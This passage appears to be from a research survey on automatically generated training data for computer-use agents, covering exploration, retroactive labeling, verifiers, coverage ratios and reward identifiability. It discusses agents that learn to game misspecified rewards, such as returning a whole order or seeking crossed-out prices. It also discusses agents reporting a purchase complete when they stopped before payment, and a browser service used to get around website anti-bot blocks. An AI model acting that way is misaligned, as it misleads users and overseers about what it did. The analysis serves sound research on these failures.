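Real files don't help much if the exploring model can't use them sensibly. In ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, useful exploration requires some knowledge of both chemistry and the menus. OS-Wizard supplies documentation and tutorials, and lets the agent submit commands in the application's own language. Displaying hydrogen bonds in ChimeraX takes ten actions through the menus and dialogs, three if the agent types the command into the interface, and one if it submits the command directly.

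Part of the data comes from separate rollouts that each pursue a task, and the rest comes from a tree. At the start of the tree, a model proposes ten different actions, and then ten more from each resulting state. Several workers explore this tree in parallel. Each worker keeps seven of every ten second-level states, always including the two with snapshots, and tries up to four actions from each state it keeps.

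In a pilot run, 53.8% of proposed actions passed validation. A worker continues from a snapshot until it has four valid results, but from the other five states it makes only four attempts, which yield 2.15 valid results on average. The expected number of branches per worker is therefore

10 × (2 × 4 + 5 × 2.15) ≈ 188

Branching stops after these three actions. A model then uses five relevant tutorials and the actions so far to write an instruction for a whole task, which includes both those actions and the ones still to come. An agent continues for up to 13 more actions. The instruction is therefore retroactive only for the first three recorded actions, since the agent takes the rest after it is written.

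OS-Wizard's verification also changes once there is an instruction. Every action must run without an error, both before and after that point. Before there is an instruction, a reward model also judges whether each interface action led to a valid change. It doesn't check commands this way, so a command that colors the wrong part of a molecule can pass. Once there is an instruction, the reward model judges only whether the agent has completed the task, and OS-Wizard discards the trajectory if the agent hasn't done so by the sixteenth action. As in NNetNav, the reward model (here GPT-5.6-Sol) also proposes some of the instructions and actions.

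Liu and colleagues tested the data on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B. Liu and colleagues implemented the two comparison methods themselves, based on the OS-Genesis and *ANCHOR* papers.

| Training data | Samples | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.9 |
| Task-driven | 10,000 | 13.0 |
| Branching from demonstrations | 10,000 | 18.9 |
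| OS-Wizard | 10,000 | 36.5 |
| OS-Wizard, trajectories without commands | 20,000 | 26.6 |
| OS-Wizard, separate rollouts only | 20,000 | 30.7 |
| OS-Wizard, tree only | 20,000 | 41.4 |
| OS-Wizard, mixed | 20,000 | 55.0 |
| OS-Wizard, all data | 54,938 | 64.1 |

With all the data, the model's success rate exceeded the reported human rate of 59.8% and GPT-5.6-Sol's 42.6%. On OSWorld, where it used only the ordinary interface, its success rate improved from 39.1% to 42.9%.

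Commands seem to explain a large part of the improvement on ScienceBoard, since the model did much worse when trained only on trajectories without them. But selecting trajectories without commands probably also changed the mix of applications, because nearly a third of the full dataset comes from general-purpose software. Commands can't explain all of the improvement, because the model's score still rose from 12.1% to 52.5% on the benchmark's astronomy program, which has no command interface.

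Tree exploration produced better data than separate rollouts, and a mixture of the two was better than either alone. The datasets being compared also differ in their mix of applications, because the data for Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, comes only from separate rollouts.

The evidence for tutorials is less direct. In runs without tutorials in KAlgebra (a mathematics program) and GRASS GIS (a mapping program), 75.71% of branches reached the action limit without completing their task. The main text doesn't give the same figure for runs with tutorials, or compare models trained on data collected with and without them.

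### One instruction for one click

Of these methods, only *DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) writes every instruction after the action is recorded, and each instruction covers a single click. A program first arranges several Linux applications on one desktop, with prepared content, overlapping windows and a particular visual style. It then picks elements and clicks on their visible parts without pursuing a task.

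The program chooses elements based on their role, such as button or menu item, and their size. It can still choose elements that have rarely produced a change, which matters in the spreadsheet because "Sort" does nothing on an empty sheet but may work in a later session with data. Gurbuz and colleagues describe the rule in words but don't give the weights. If, for example, "Sort" had a tenth of the weight of each of 119 other elements, the program would still pick it about once in 1,200 clicks.

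For each click, DeskForge records the screenshots before and after, the target, and which elements appeared, disappeared, moved or changed. It combines the accessibility trees with the positions of the windows to determine which part of a button another window covers. The dataset has 917,000 clicks and 1.2 million screens from 19 applications. These come from about 324,000 arrangements of the desktop, an average of fewer than three clicks per arrangement. DeskForge therefore covers many starting states but records few long sequences of clicks.

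It also covers only some kinds of software and actions. Gurbuz and colleagues excluded applications whose main view is a single drawing surface, because the accessibility tree doesn't describe what is on it. All the recorded actions are clicks, so no example shows an agent dragging across cells or using a keyboard shortcut.

Qwen3.6-27B writes the instructions. It receives both screenshots, a copy of the first with the target outlined, a close-up of the target, and a text hint with the element's role, its name and the kinds of change that followed. It can write three versions of the same request, from concise to detailed, or decline if the click has no clear purpose. A second pass, which can also decline, turns descriptions of clicks into goals, so "Click Yes" becomes "Confirm enabling screen-reader support."

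The training portion contains 760,850 clicks and 551,651 instructions, so at least 27% of the clicks have no instruction. The share could be much higher, since one click can have three instructions. These counts don't separate clicks that the model declined to label from those that later filters removed. A human reviewer judged 97.8% of 180 randomly chosen instructions to be sound, which suggests that declining and filtering together work well.

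DeskForge trains a narrower skill than the other methods: grounding, or finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. Gurbuz and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 200,000 examples, and all four improved on every test. Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 76.11% to 87.50% on applications absent from the training data, and from 30.17% to 41.68% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which includes professional software that DeskForge doesn't run. InternVL3.5-8B gained much less on outside benchmarks, averaging 1.5 points.

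Better grounding also helped with longer tasks. Gurbuz and colleagues had an unchanged planner, Qwen3.6-27B, choose each action and describe its target, while a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, found the target on the screen. Fine-tuning the smaller model raised the number of tasks the pair completed from 31 to 50 of 119 in WebArena-Infinity, a set of generated browser applications, and from 3 to 15 of 100 in OpenApps, another set of simulated applications.

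The planner supplied the sequence of actions in both cases, so these gains don't show that single-click instructions teach planning. They also don't show whether choosing elements by role and size is better than choosing them uniformly, because every fine-tuned model was trained on data collected with the same rule.

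## Which tasks are never labeled because exploration missed them?

A labeler can describe only what a trajectory contains, so a task that no agent carries out never gets a correct label. An episode that reaches an online shop's returns form may still add no example of a return to the training data, because pruning can end it early, the labeler can describe it as a different task, or the verifier can reject it.

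### The chance that a task gets in

Take one task and one episode. Let r be the probability that the explorer would carry out the task if nothing stopped the episode, and u the probability that pruning lets it finish. Let n be the probability that the labeler then names this task, and v the probability that the verifier accepts the result. The probability that the episode adds an example of the task is

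q = r × u × n × v

The chance of getting at least one example from N independent episodes is

1 − (1 − q)^N

u, n and v each apply only to episodes that passed the earlier stages, so multiplying them doesn't assume the stages are independent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the explorer returns a parcel in 1% of episodes, pruning keeps half of those, the labeler labels the task correctly 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 70% of the correctly labeled trajectories. Then q = 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0028. After 200 episodes, the chance of having at least one example is 43%, and the expected number is 0.56.

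If a better exploration policy raised r to 0.2, the expected number of examples would be about 11, and the chance of none would be about one in 100,000. Improving the later stages helps much less. With a perfect labeler, a perfect verifier and no pruning, but r still at 0.01, the expected number would be only two. If r is zero, q is also zero, and no number of episodes will produce an example.

Collecting more episodes makes a rare task less likely to be missing, but the task stays just as rare relative to others. Suppose finding a utensil organizer has a reach of 0.2 and the same later probabilities as returning a parcel.

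| Episodes | Chance of at least one return | Expected returns | Expected organizer searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 43% | 0.56 | 11 |
| 2,000 | 99.6% | 5.6 | 112 |
| 20,000 | nearly 100% | 56 | 1,120 |

Each row has 20 searches for every return. Researchers could throw away the surplus searches, but after 2,000 episodes that would leave only about 11 examples of the two tasks combined. A memory of visited pages can change the ratio by letting later episodes start from the returns form.

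A task can also go unlabeled after the program has reached it. In DeskForge, the dataset of single desktop clicks, the labeler may decline to write an instruction when it can't infer a goal. Gurbuz and colleagues then have a model revise each instruction so that its goal is recognizable from the screenshot taken before the click. A button whose purpose becomes clear only after the click may therefore get no instruction.

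Missing tasks are hard to notice in a finished dataset. For NNetNav, Murty and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the common intents on each website and sort the instructions by intent. The live sites averaged 25 intents with a perplexity of 16.2, which means the instructions were about as varied as an even split among 16 intents. But GPT-4o derived the intents from the collected instructions, so a task that exploration never reached could not lower the perplexity. Finding such gaps requires an outside list of tasks, such as a benchmark or the official manual used to test *SEE* on DingTalk.

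### The same choice every time

Murty and colleagues compared BAGEL's flight bookings with a benchmark and found that all of the bookings were in December, while the test dates were spread more evenly. They don't explain why. On the similar choose-date page, the calendar opened in December, so if the flight page's calendar did too, a December date would have taken the fewest clicks. Each booking was valid by itself, so there was no reason for the labeler or the filter to reject it.

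It is less clear at which stage BAGEL lost the benchmark's search tasks, such as opening the ninth result. The explorer may never have clicked on a ninth result, or it may have clicked on one and the labeler described it by title instead of position. More exploration would help only in the first case.

Researchers sometimes narrow the explorer's choices themselves. When Murty and colleagues ran NNetNav on live websites, they instructed the explorer to use the dates 1 to 3 January 2025 on Booking and Google Flights. If it obeys, it will never search for a week in June, however many episodes it runs. On a site for scientific papers, they told it to open the HTML version and never the PDF. Instructions can also widen the data. On Google Maps, for example, they told the explorer to search for places around the world.

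The choice of websites can also leave tasks unlabeled. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a system that trains agents by reinforcement learning, kept only sites from two lists of the most popular sites, to avoid distraction from unusual ones. A small town's library catalog would not make those lists, so exploration would miss its unusual reservation form.

### Logins, purchases and messages

Explorers never reach other tasks because researchers forbid them. On the 15 live websites in the NNetNav dataset, Murty and colleagues barred the explorer from logging in, creating accounts and submitting content, and required it to stop if continuing required a login. In Explorer, Pahuja and colleagues had the agents stop at logins, payment requests and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to keep programs out. They also instructed the proposer and the refiner to suggest only tasks that don't require a login.

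These rules are sensible because an agent exploring a live shop could spend real money, and one exploring a forum could post nonsense that other people have to read or delete. Many agents at once can overload a website, so Murty and colleagues ran at most ten in parallel and made each wait half a second between actions. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also point out that letting a poorly trained agent log in unsupervised is dangerous, and that changing data on other companies' websites creates legal risk.

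Fara-1.5 is a family of browser agents trained with a successor to the FaraGen pipeline. While collecting data on live sites, the agent can ask a simulated user for missing information, such as a preferred color or how to sort a list. Before the simulated user answers, another model checks whether the question is leading toward a real login, checkout, message, public post or final booking step. If so, the pipeline stops the episode and discards the trajectory.

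These rules exclude tasks because of their consequences, so the missing tasks are often the ones where a mistake would harm the user most. Logins protect users' messages, orders and money. An agent that searches for the wrong organizer can search again, but it may not be able to take back a message sent to the wrong person. The overlap is imperfect, since viewing old orders requires a login but changes nothing, and a mistake in looking up the dose of a medicine can matter a great deal even though the search requires no login.

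NNetNav also ran without these limits on WebArena's self-hosted websites, where it produced tasks such as posting on forums, creating software projects and managing orders. The live sites differ from the self-hosted ones in other ways too, but Murty and colleagues state that the ban on logging in inherently limits the tasks an agent can do on live sites.

The gap is less obvious in Explorer's data, because it contains instructions to buy things, such as a particular three-seat sofa from IKEA. The agents are supposed to stop before paying. Pahuja and colleagues prompt the verifier to count a purchase as successful once the agent has added the product to the cart or reached the checkout page, even if it then runs into a login. The labeler's prompt also favors tasks that involve transactions.

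Many websites try to block agents. In *OpenForgeRL*, blocks based on network address or CAPTCHAs initially affected 40% of attempts, and a browser service designed to avoid them reduced this to nearly zero. But *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports that some websites in OSWorld's tasks now block automated browsers even when the traffic goes through residential internet connections. An agent that gets past a block can also still do harm by making a real purchase or sending a real message.

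Tests often also omit blocked websites. *PRO-CUA* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, excludes sites with strict anti-bot systems from both training and evaluation. Pahuja and colleagues report their main Mind2Web-Live results on 83 of the 104 tasks because the websites for the others denied access. These exclusions are reasonable, since a failure on a blocked site may not reflect the agent's ability. But if a site is missing from both training and testing, we can't tell from the score whether leaving it out of training mattered.

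### Step limits and empty accounts

A step limit also excludes some tasks entirely. OS-Wizard discards trajectories that are unfinished after 16 actions, so its data can't include a task that needs at least 17, however many branches it explores. The trajectories that Liu and colleagues kept average only 5.03 steps. Allowing commands brings some long tasks within the limit, because one command can replace ten clicks, but only in applications that accept commands.

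Murty and colleagues collected 10,272 NNetNav demonstrations with a limit of 40 actions, and 1,057 (about 10%) have more than 20. *OpenForgeRL* limits browser tasks to 20 turns to reduce training costs. With that limit, NNetNav could not have collected those 1,057 trajectories at their current length, though some contain detours, and a better explorer might complete the same tasks in fewer actions. Pruning removes other tasks that start slowly, well before they reach any limit.

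*OpenCUA* (2025), which collects demonstrations from people, required tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected those with fewer than five. If both projects count steps the same way, BAGEL's limit of 15 actions would exclude every task that meets *OpenCUA*'s requirement.

Even an agent with permission to log in and plenty of steps may find no data to work with. A new account in the shop has no orders, so an explorer can open the returns form but can't return anything. It could buy an organizer first, but that lengthens the task, and the shop may not accept a return until it has delivered the parcel. Similarly, an explorer can't reply to, forward or delete emails in an empty inbox, or sort an empty spreadsheet.

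Accounts are also difficult to set up in a test environment. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* excludes eight of OSWorld's Google Drive tasks because of problems with Google accounts and login credentials. *OpenCUA* avoids empty starting states by recording people on their own computers, which probably contain years of files and personal settings. This creates a privacy problem, so the project used consent forms and several layers of protection for the annotators' data.

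### Copies, personas and hints

A self-hosted copy of a website removes most of the reasons for the access rules. A purchase there spends no real money, and resetting the database undoes it. Someone has to build the copy, but Awadallah and colleagues have automated part of this work. They record people using a website, and a coding agent turns the recordings into a specification and then a working copy. People review the copy and the agent corrects it, usually over three to five rounds.

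They used this method to build six environments for activities such as email, scheduling and managing machine-learning experiments. The databases start with realistic content. For example, the email account belongs to a fictional employee of a small IT company and contains project discussions and meeting invitations that are consistent with each other.

The model that proposes tasks can query the database as well as browse the site, so it can propose a task about an invitation that no explorer has found through the interface. An agent still has to find the invitation when it carries out the task. But a gap can now arise earlier, when people record themselves using the website. The reviewers aim for a copy that behaves like the website in the recordings, so the copy may lack functions that nobody used in them.

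Fara1.5-9B, which trained partly on trajectories from these environments, completed 71.8% of new tasks in them. GPT-5.4, which produced the demonstrations, completed 79.4%. Fara-7B, an earlier model trained only on data from the open web, completed 18.8%.

Missing data probably explains only part of the gap between the two Fara models. The newer one started from a different base model and learned from demonstrations by a stronger agent. Fara-7B had also learned never to take irreversible steps such as submitting a form, so in some of the failed email tasks it may have written the message correctly but stopped before sending it.

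Awadallah and colleagues also compared two training sets using the same base model. They copied four public websites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub) and tested the trained models on the real sites. A model trained on a small amount of data from unrelated sites completed 73.4% of the tasks. Adding trajectories from the four copies raised this to 83.4% and improved results on every site.

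Practice on a copy can therefore help on the real website. The second model also had more training data in total, which may account for some of the gain. Because these are public websites, the experiment doesn't test whether practice with a fictional inbox helps an agent use someone's real one.

Personas cost much less than copies. A persona who often returns clothes should make an explorer more likely to open the returns form, but it can't help if the form is behind a login that the rules forbid. There is little evidence of how much personas help. NNetNav used them for both the interaction-first and the instruction-first data in its controlled experiment, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure the effect of personas.

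Researchers can also give the pipeline hints about what people want. Murty and colleagues suggest that even sparse information about the test instructions could improve BAGEL's performance. The strongest evidence here that hints help comes from AutoPlay, which did much worse on AndroidWorld without its written guidelines. OS-Wizard uses tutorials, which tend to cover things people want to do. In the copied environments, Awadallah and colleagues give their task proposer a few human-written examples of each type of task. For live websites, they track how often each kind of task appears, which could help correct imbalances and fill gaps.

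Hints taken from a benchmark make its results harder to interpret. If researchers told BAGEL's explorer to open the ninth search result, its score would probably rise, but this would not show that exploration had become better at finding useful tasks on its own. Hints from search logs or customer-service requests collected elsewhere would make the test fairer, provided that users agreed to share them.

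### Can an agent do a task it never saw?

An agent may be able to complete a task that is missing from its training data. For example, returning a parcel involves opening an account page, choosing an order and filling in a form, and the agent may have trained on similar steps elsewhere. Its base model's pretraining data probably also included text about returns. Fara-7B completed nearly a fifth of the tasks in environments of a kind it had not trained on. The control model in the website-copy experiment completed 73.4% of tasks without having trained on trajectories from those four sites. The NNetNav agent trained only on live sites completed 9.5% of WebArena tasks, compared with 1.0% for the untrained model.

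Similar tasks elsewhere help less when a website behaves unexpectedly. For example, an agent can't learn about the shop's hidden gift-wrapping option from ordinary checkout pages, so it would have to discover the option while carrying out the user's instruction. A different date is a milder problem, since an agent that has only booked flights in December may need just a few extra clicks on the calendar to book one in October.

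Training examples that consistently stop early may do more harm than no examples. An agent trained without examples of purchases can fall back on what its base model learned about shopping. But Explorer's data pairs instructions to buy something with trajectories that end before payment, so an agent trained on it may learn that a purchase ends there. If it generalizes well from those examples, it will stop early on other websites too. Stopping before payment can be useful for safety, but the agent should then ask the user for approval rather than report that the purchase is complete.

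To measure how a missing task affects an agent's performance, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical agents. For one of them, they would replace every demonstration of returning a parcel with a demonstration of another task, keeping the total number of demonstrations the same. They could then test both agents on returns in shops that neither had seen. If both did equally well, the agent would not need the return demonstrations, at least for returns in ordinary shops.

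## What can a reward model not learn from these labels?

The pipelines described so far mostly train agents by imitation, but researchers could also use the same data to train a reward model. This model predicts a score for a trajectory given an instruction, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to do whatever scores well.

A retroactive label shows a reward model only that a certain trajectory fulfills a certain instruction. BAGEL and NNetNav discard the pairs their verifiers reject, so every score in the finished data is 1, and a reward model that returned 1 for everything would fit the data perfectly. The easiest way to add examples that score 0 is to swap instructions between trajectories. A search for a utensil organizer doesn't fulfill "Return the kettle", but a model can detect that mismatch from the topic alone. It won't learn from such pairs that setting a $35 price limit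 doesn't satisfy "under $25", or that filling in a returns form without submitting it doesn't complete a return.

The label also doesn't reflect how efficient a route was. If one agent finds the organizer in two actions and another needs twelve, both get a 1. Harmful actions are an even bigger problem, because the labeler treats whatever happened as the goal. If an explorer cancels the wrong order, the labeler may write "Cancel the order for the desk lamp", which turns the mistake into a successful demonstration.

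### Two reward functions that fit the same data

Suppose an order in the online shop contains a utensil organizer and a kettle. One collected trajectory searches for an organizer priced at $25 or less, and another returns only the organizer. No explorer has ticked "Select all" and returned the whole order.

Reward function A gives a 1 if the agent fulfilled the instruction and changed nothing else. Reward function B gives a 1 if the agent fulfilled the instruction, whatever else it did.

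| | Searches with a $25 limit (collected) | Returns only the organizer (collected) | Returns the whole order (not collected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find a utensil organizer for under $25" | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| "Return the utensil organizer" | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 0, B: 1 |

A and B agree on every collected trajectory, even when the instructions are swapped, so the data can't show which is right. An agent trained with B may learn to tick "Select all" if that is quicker than finding the organizer in a long order.

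Wider exploration alone might not settle this. If an explorer returned the whole order, the labeler would probably write "Return everything in the order", which adds a row to the table but leaves the disputed cell empty. To fill that cell, someone still has to score the trajectory against the instruction to return only the organizer.

### What more data would not settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in general. It treats a source of data as a function f that maps a reward function to observations. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), even infinite data can't distinguish R₁ from R₂, and the reward is only partially identifiable. This is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result, such as the same best policy.

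Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations by an optimal agent leave the reward effectively unconstrained in states the agent never visits. The main restriction is that the reward must not make it optimal to leave the visited states in some new way. This result holds for a demonstrator that takes each optimal action at least some of the time, which an explorer is not guaranteed to do. If "Select all" never appears in an explorer's trajectories, the reason may be that it never tried the box.

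Even the exact total reward of every possible trajectory from a starting state does not fully determine the reward function. Let Φ assign a number to each state, with zero for the starting states, and let γ be the discount on later rewards. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ changes neither the totals nor the best policy, so this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards for transitions that no agent could reach are also undetermined, which is harmless in a fixed environment. But if exploration misses a page that agents can reach, such as a form for returning a purchase, the undetermined rewards there can do harm because a trained agent may open it.

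A harmless ambiguity in a learned reward can start to matter when a website changes. Suppose "Continue" used to open a summary page and now places the order. Skalse and colleagues show that, for many kinds of data, the learned reward can take any value where an action's consequences have changed. The result holds only if the reward depends on the next state as well as the current state and action.

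These theorems assume a finite set of fully observed states, unlimited data and a correct model of how the data arose. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, so they usually leave more undetermined. Comparisons between trajectories tend to carry more information than optimal demonstrations. Asking which of the two returns better fulfills "Return the utensil organizer" would separate A from B, but only if someone had collected both returns.

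### The coverage ratio

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, has a standard measure of how badly the data misses what a policy needs. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it as

C = max over (s, a) of μ_target(s, a) / μ_data(s, a)

Here μ_target is how often the target policy takes action a in state s, and μ_data is how often that pair occurs in the data. The formal name is the concentrability coefficient.

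Suppose refunds make up 5% of what users ask for but 0.05% of the collected tasks. The ratio for refunds is 5 / 0.05 = 100. A dataset of 10,000 demonstrations would contain 5 refunds, instead of the 500 it would contain if it matched users' requests. If exploration found no refunds at all, the ratio would be unbounded. Because C is the maximum ratio across tasks, even perfect coverage of every other task would not bring C below the ratio for refunds.

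The ratio can be worse for individual steps than for whole tasks. If half of users' refunds go to a gift card, but only a tenth of those in the data do, the ratio for that option is 2.5 / 0.005 = 500.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of samples sufficient to get within a given distance of the best policy grows in proportion to this ratio. If the ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. This is a worst-case result that does not account for what a language model learned in pretraining.

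The definition also assumes that samples come independently from one fixed distribution and that the learner already knows the reward. Steps in a web episode are not independent, and here the model has to learn the reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no one can compute the ratio exactly from the data, because it depends on an unknown best policy. A shop could still use its customer-service records to estimate how often users want refunds.

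For learned rewards, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a different coefficient, which *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) also adopts. The coefficient compares a candidate reward model's error on the target behavior with its error on the data. It can stay finite for unvisited pages if the candidates have enough in common to generalize. But A and B agree on the collected pairs and differ by 1 on the uncollected one, so the coefficient can be infinite for a set of candidates that contains both. The 2023 paper's guarantee also requires bounded rewards and a set of candidates that includes the true reward.

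Li and colleagues adapt the ratio to hindsight labels. They bound the difference Δ between the trained agent's choices and an expert's:

Δ ≤ √(L_E / 2) + 2(T − 1) κ √(L_H / 2) + 2(T − 1) δ

T is the maximum number of steps, and κ is the coverage ratio over instructions and histories. L_E and L_H measure how poorly the agent fits the expert and relabeled demonstrations, and δ measures how far the relabeled behavior departs from the expert's. (This is the form in the proof. The main text simplifies the first term and drops a constant of 1/4.)

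With T = 40, κ = 100 and an L_H of only 0.0001, the middle term is about 55, although Δ cannot exceed 1. The bound therefore shows which quantities matter but doesn't predict performance. It also assumes that the relabeled data covers every situation the expert could encounter, and a single missing task violates that assumption.

In their simulated household experiment, an agent trained on 800 human demonstrations plus relabeled trajectories always succeeded at putting an object somewhere, the most common relabeled goal. It succeeded 54.85% of the time at examining an object under a lamp, a task that made up less than 5% of the relabeled data. That task was also rare in the original demonstrations, so relabeling was not the only cause of the lower success rate.

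Li and colleagues partly correct such imbalances by sampling harder tasks more often. A demonstration with n relevant actions out of T_d has a sampling weight of (n / T_d)^0.8 × n, so one with eight relevant actions out of ten gets about 3.3 times the weight of one with two out of two. With 1,600 human demonstrations, removing the weights reduced success in unfamiliar rooms from 96.3% to 88.1%.

### Grades instead of verdicts

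OS-Genesis uses a graded score where BAGEL and NNetNav use a yes-or-no verdict. Sun and colleagues give GPT-4o the instruction, the low-level instructions for every step and the last three screenshots. It returns a score R from 1 to 5 based on completion and coherence, and training draws trajectory i with probability

P(i) = R_i / Σ R_k

A trajectory that scores 1 is therefore drawn a fifth as often as one that scores 5. If 40% of the trajectories scored 5 and the rest scored 2, the low-scoring ones would still make up 37.5% of the draws.

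The score partly reflects the agent's route, since GPT-4o has to look for redundant steps. But the prompt also suggests a higher score for a valuable attempt at a complex task, even if the agent didn't finish it, so a 3 could mean a half-finished return or a very good try at something harder. If an agent accidentally returned the kettle early in a long episode, the last three screenshots might not show it, and GPT-4o would have to notice it in the low-level instructions.

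Sun and colleagues compared this graded sampling with using all trajectories equally and with keeping only the complete ones. Graded sampling helped most on AndroidWorld and on AndroidControl tasks that give only the overall goal. Keeping only complete trajectories helped slightly on such high-level tasks but hurt performance on single-step instructions. All three methods outperformed the untrained models on single-step instructions, which fits the idea that failed attempts contain useful actions. But the experiment tested agents that imitate the trajectories, not a reward model trained on the scores.

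For 100 sampled trajectories, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.813 on phones and 0.798 on the web. Scores from the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.729 on phones and 0.788 on the web.

Rank correlation measures whether two raters put trajectories in the same order, so a judge that always scored one point too high would still have a correlation of 1. The extra point would affect training, which samples trajectories in proportion to their scores. A trajectory scored 1 is sampled 25% as often as one scored 4, but if both scores rise by a point, it is sampled 40% as often. The human raters also followed the same guidelines as GPT-4o, so their agreement with it isn't evidence that a good attempt should be rewarded.

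### How often are verifiers right?

For a dataset that keeps only accepted pairs, the most important measure is precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct. Precision depends on both the verifier and how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct pairs and 10% of wrong ones. Its precision is 90% if half of all pairs are correct, but falls to 50% if only one in ten is. Labels may therefore be least reliable for difficult tasks, which are often also the rarest in the data.

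Human labels can be wrong too. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) collected expert ratings of more than 1,300 web trajectories to test 12 language-model judges. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 of the benchmark's trajectories that had been labeled successful and rejected 8, or 27% (95% confidence interval roughly 14% to 44%). In one of the 8, the agent was supposed to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the picture showed a phone screen. The sample came from trajectories that looked especially good, so it may not represent the whole benchmark.

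In *AgentRewardBench*, experts also rated side effects and unnecessary repetition separately from success, but a retroactive label doesn't separate them. Such judgments are harder to automate. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, automatic verifiers consistently agreed less with people about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded.

Errors in the reference labels can also make a verifier look worse than it is. *AgentRewardBench* found that rule-based checks reject many valid trajectories. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, one annotator identified 37 successful desktop trajectories that the benchmark's scripts had rejected and another identified 35, with 34 in common. When a verifier correctly accepts one of these trajectories, the benchmark counts that as a mistake.

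In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each judged 150 trajectories and disagreed on 74. They could answer "broken task" or "unclear" as well as decide whether the agent had failed, so the 49% disagreement rate is not an error rate. Still, replacing one strong judge with another can change many labels.

*ANCHOR* attributes most of the 13 disagreements between its verifier and human annotators to minor borderline cases. If the verifier had accepted all 100 sampled trajectories, which the description suggests but doesn't state, the 87% agreement is also the verifier's precision.

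### When one model explores, labels and judges

A verifier helps most when it makes different mistakes from the labeler. Suppose a labeler gets 10 of 100 trajectories wrong, and a verifier accepts every correct label and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Two of the 92 accepted pairs are then mislabeled, or 2.2%. If the same model does both jobs, and five of the wrong labels come from a misreading it repeats when verifying, it accepts those five and catches four of the other five. Six of the 96 accepted pairs are then mislabeled, or 6.3%.

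In the shop, the model might read an organizer's crossed-out price of $24 as the current price, which is $30. As the explorer, it picks that organizer. As the labeler, it writes "Find an organizer for under $25", and as the verifier, it finds the price of $24 and accepts. Running the check again may well give the same answer. Random errors tend to average out as a dataset grows, but a reward model trained on this data would learn to accept crossed-out prices, and reinforcement learning could then teach an agent to look for them.

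*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed trajectories and compares different judges. Human annotators found 5.9% of accepted labels invalid with a single judge, 4.4% when the same model labeled and verified, and 2.9% when two different models did.

This is weak evidence for using different models. The percentages correspond to 10 invalid labels out of 169 for the single judge and 4 out of 137 for the two different models, a difference that chance could explain. The same-model version also used Qwen2.5-72B to write the labels, while the other two used GPT-4o-mini, so the labeler changed along with the verifier. Agents trained on the data from these two versions completed 26.0% and 26.5% of 200 test tasks, a difference of one task.

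### Turning failures into labels

Discarding failures removes the near misses needed to train a reward model. In BAGEL's choose-date run, for example, the pair that the filter rejected for a missing submission would have been a useful training example with a reward of zero. Go-Browse kept its failed trajectories as well as its successes, so its data is more useful for this purpose.

Ding relabels failures from agents that had an instruction from the start. In one example, an agent compares seven suppliers but picks one just above the price cap. It fails the original task but completes a comparison that another instruction could describe. The pipeline discards trajectories with serious errors, extracts what the agent achieved, and has GPT-4o-mini write a new instruction. Qwen2.5-72B then verifies it.

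The agent learns to imitate each relabeled trajectory under its new instruction, and a preference method also trains the model to rate the new instruction as a better fit than the original. Both instructions are paired with the same trajectory, so the model can only distinguish the pairs by how the instructions differ. A reward model would need to learn these differences to judge near misses.

For the WebArena test, GPT-3.5-turbo collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes on 612 tasks, and Ding tested the trained models on the other 200. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B.

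| Training data | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2 |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9 |
| Successes only | 17.8 |
| Relabeling with random instructions | 20.4 |
| Relabeling without a confidence filter | 22.3 |
| Relabeling without preference pairs | 24.0 |
| Full method | 26.5 |

Relabeling added 8.7 points over training on successes alone. But random instructions added 2.6 points, and even training on failures paired with instructions they hadn't fulfilled improved on the untrained model. An agent can apparently learn something about websites or action formats from wrongly labeled trajectories. Random instructions wouldn't help a reward model in this way, because it has to learn whether a trajectory matches its instruction.

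Ding also gives a rule for how much label noise is tolerable. At 97.1% precision, relabeling helps as long as one wrong label does less than about 33 times as much harm as one correct label does good. The rule averages over all tasks, so if most of the wrong labels concerned refunds, the reward model could be badly wrong about refunds while the average looked excellent. Stricter filtering can also discard valid labels, since annotators judged 12 of 31 rejected labels to be valid.

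Relabeling can make the data more varied. Ding sorted the tasks into 18 groups. The relabeled failures covered 14 of them, and the successes covered 11. Relabeling more than failures also helps. With 800 human demonstrations, Li and colleagues' agent succeeded in 67.9% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms when they relabeled only the final goals of failed trajectories, and in 83.6% when they relabeled every goal reached along the way.

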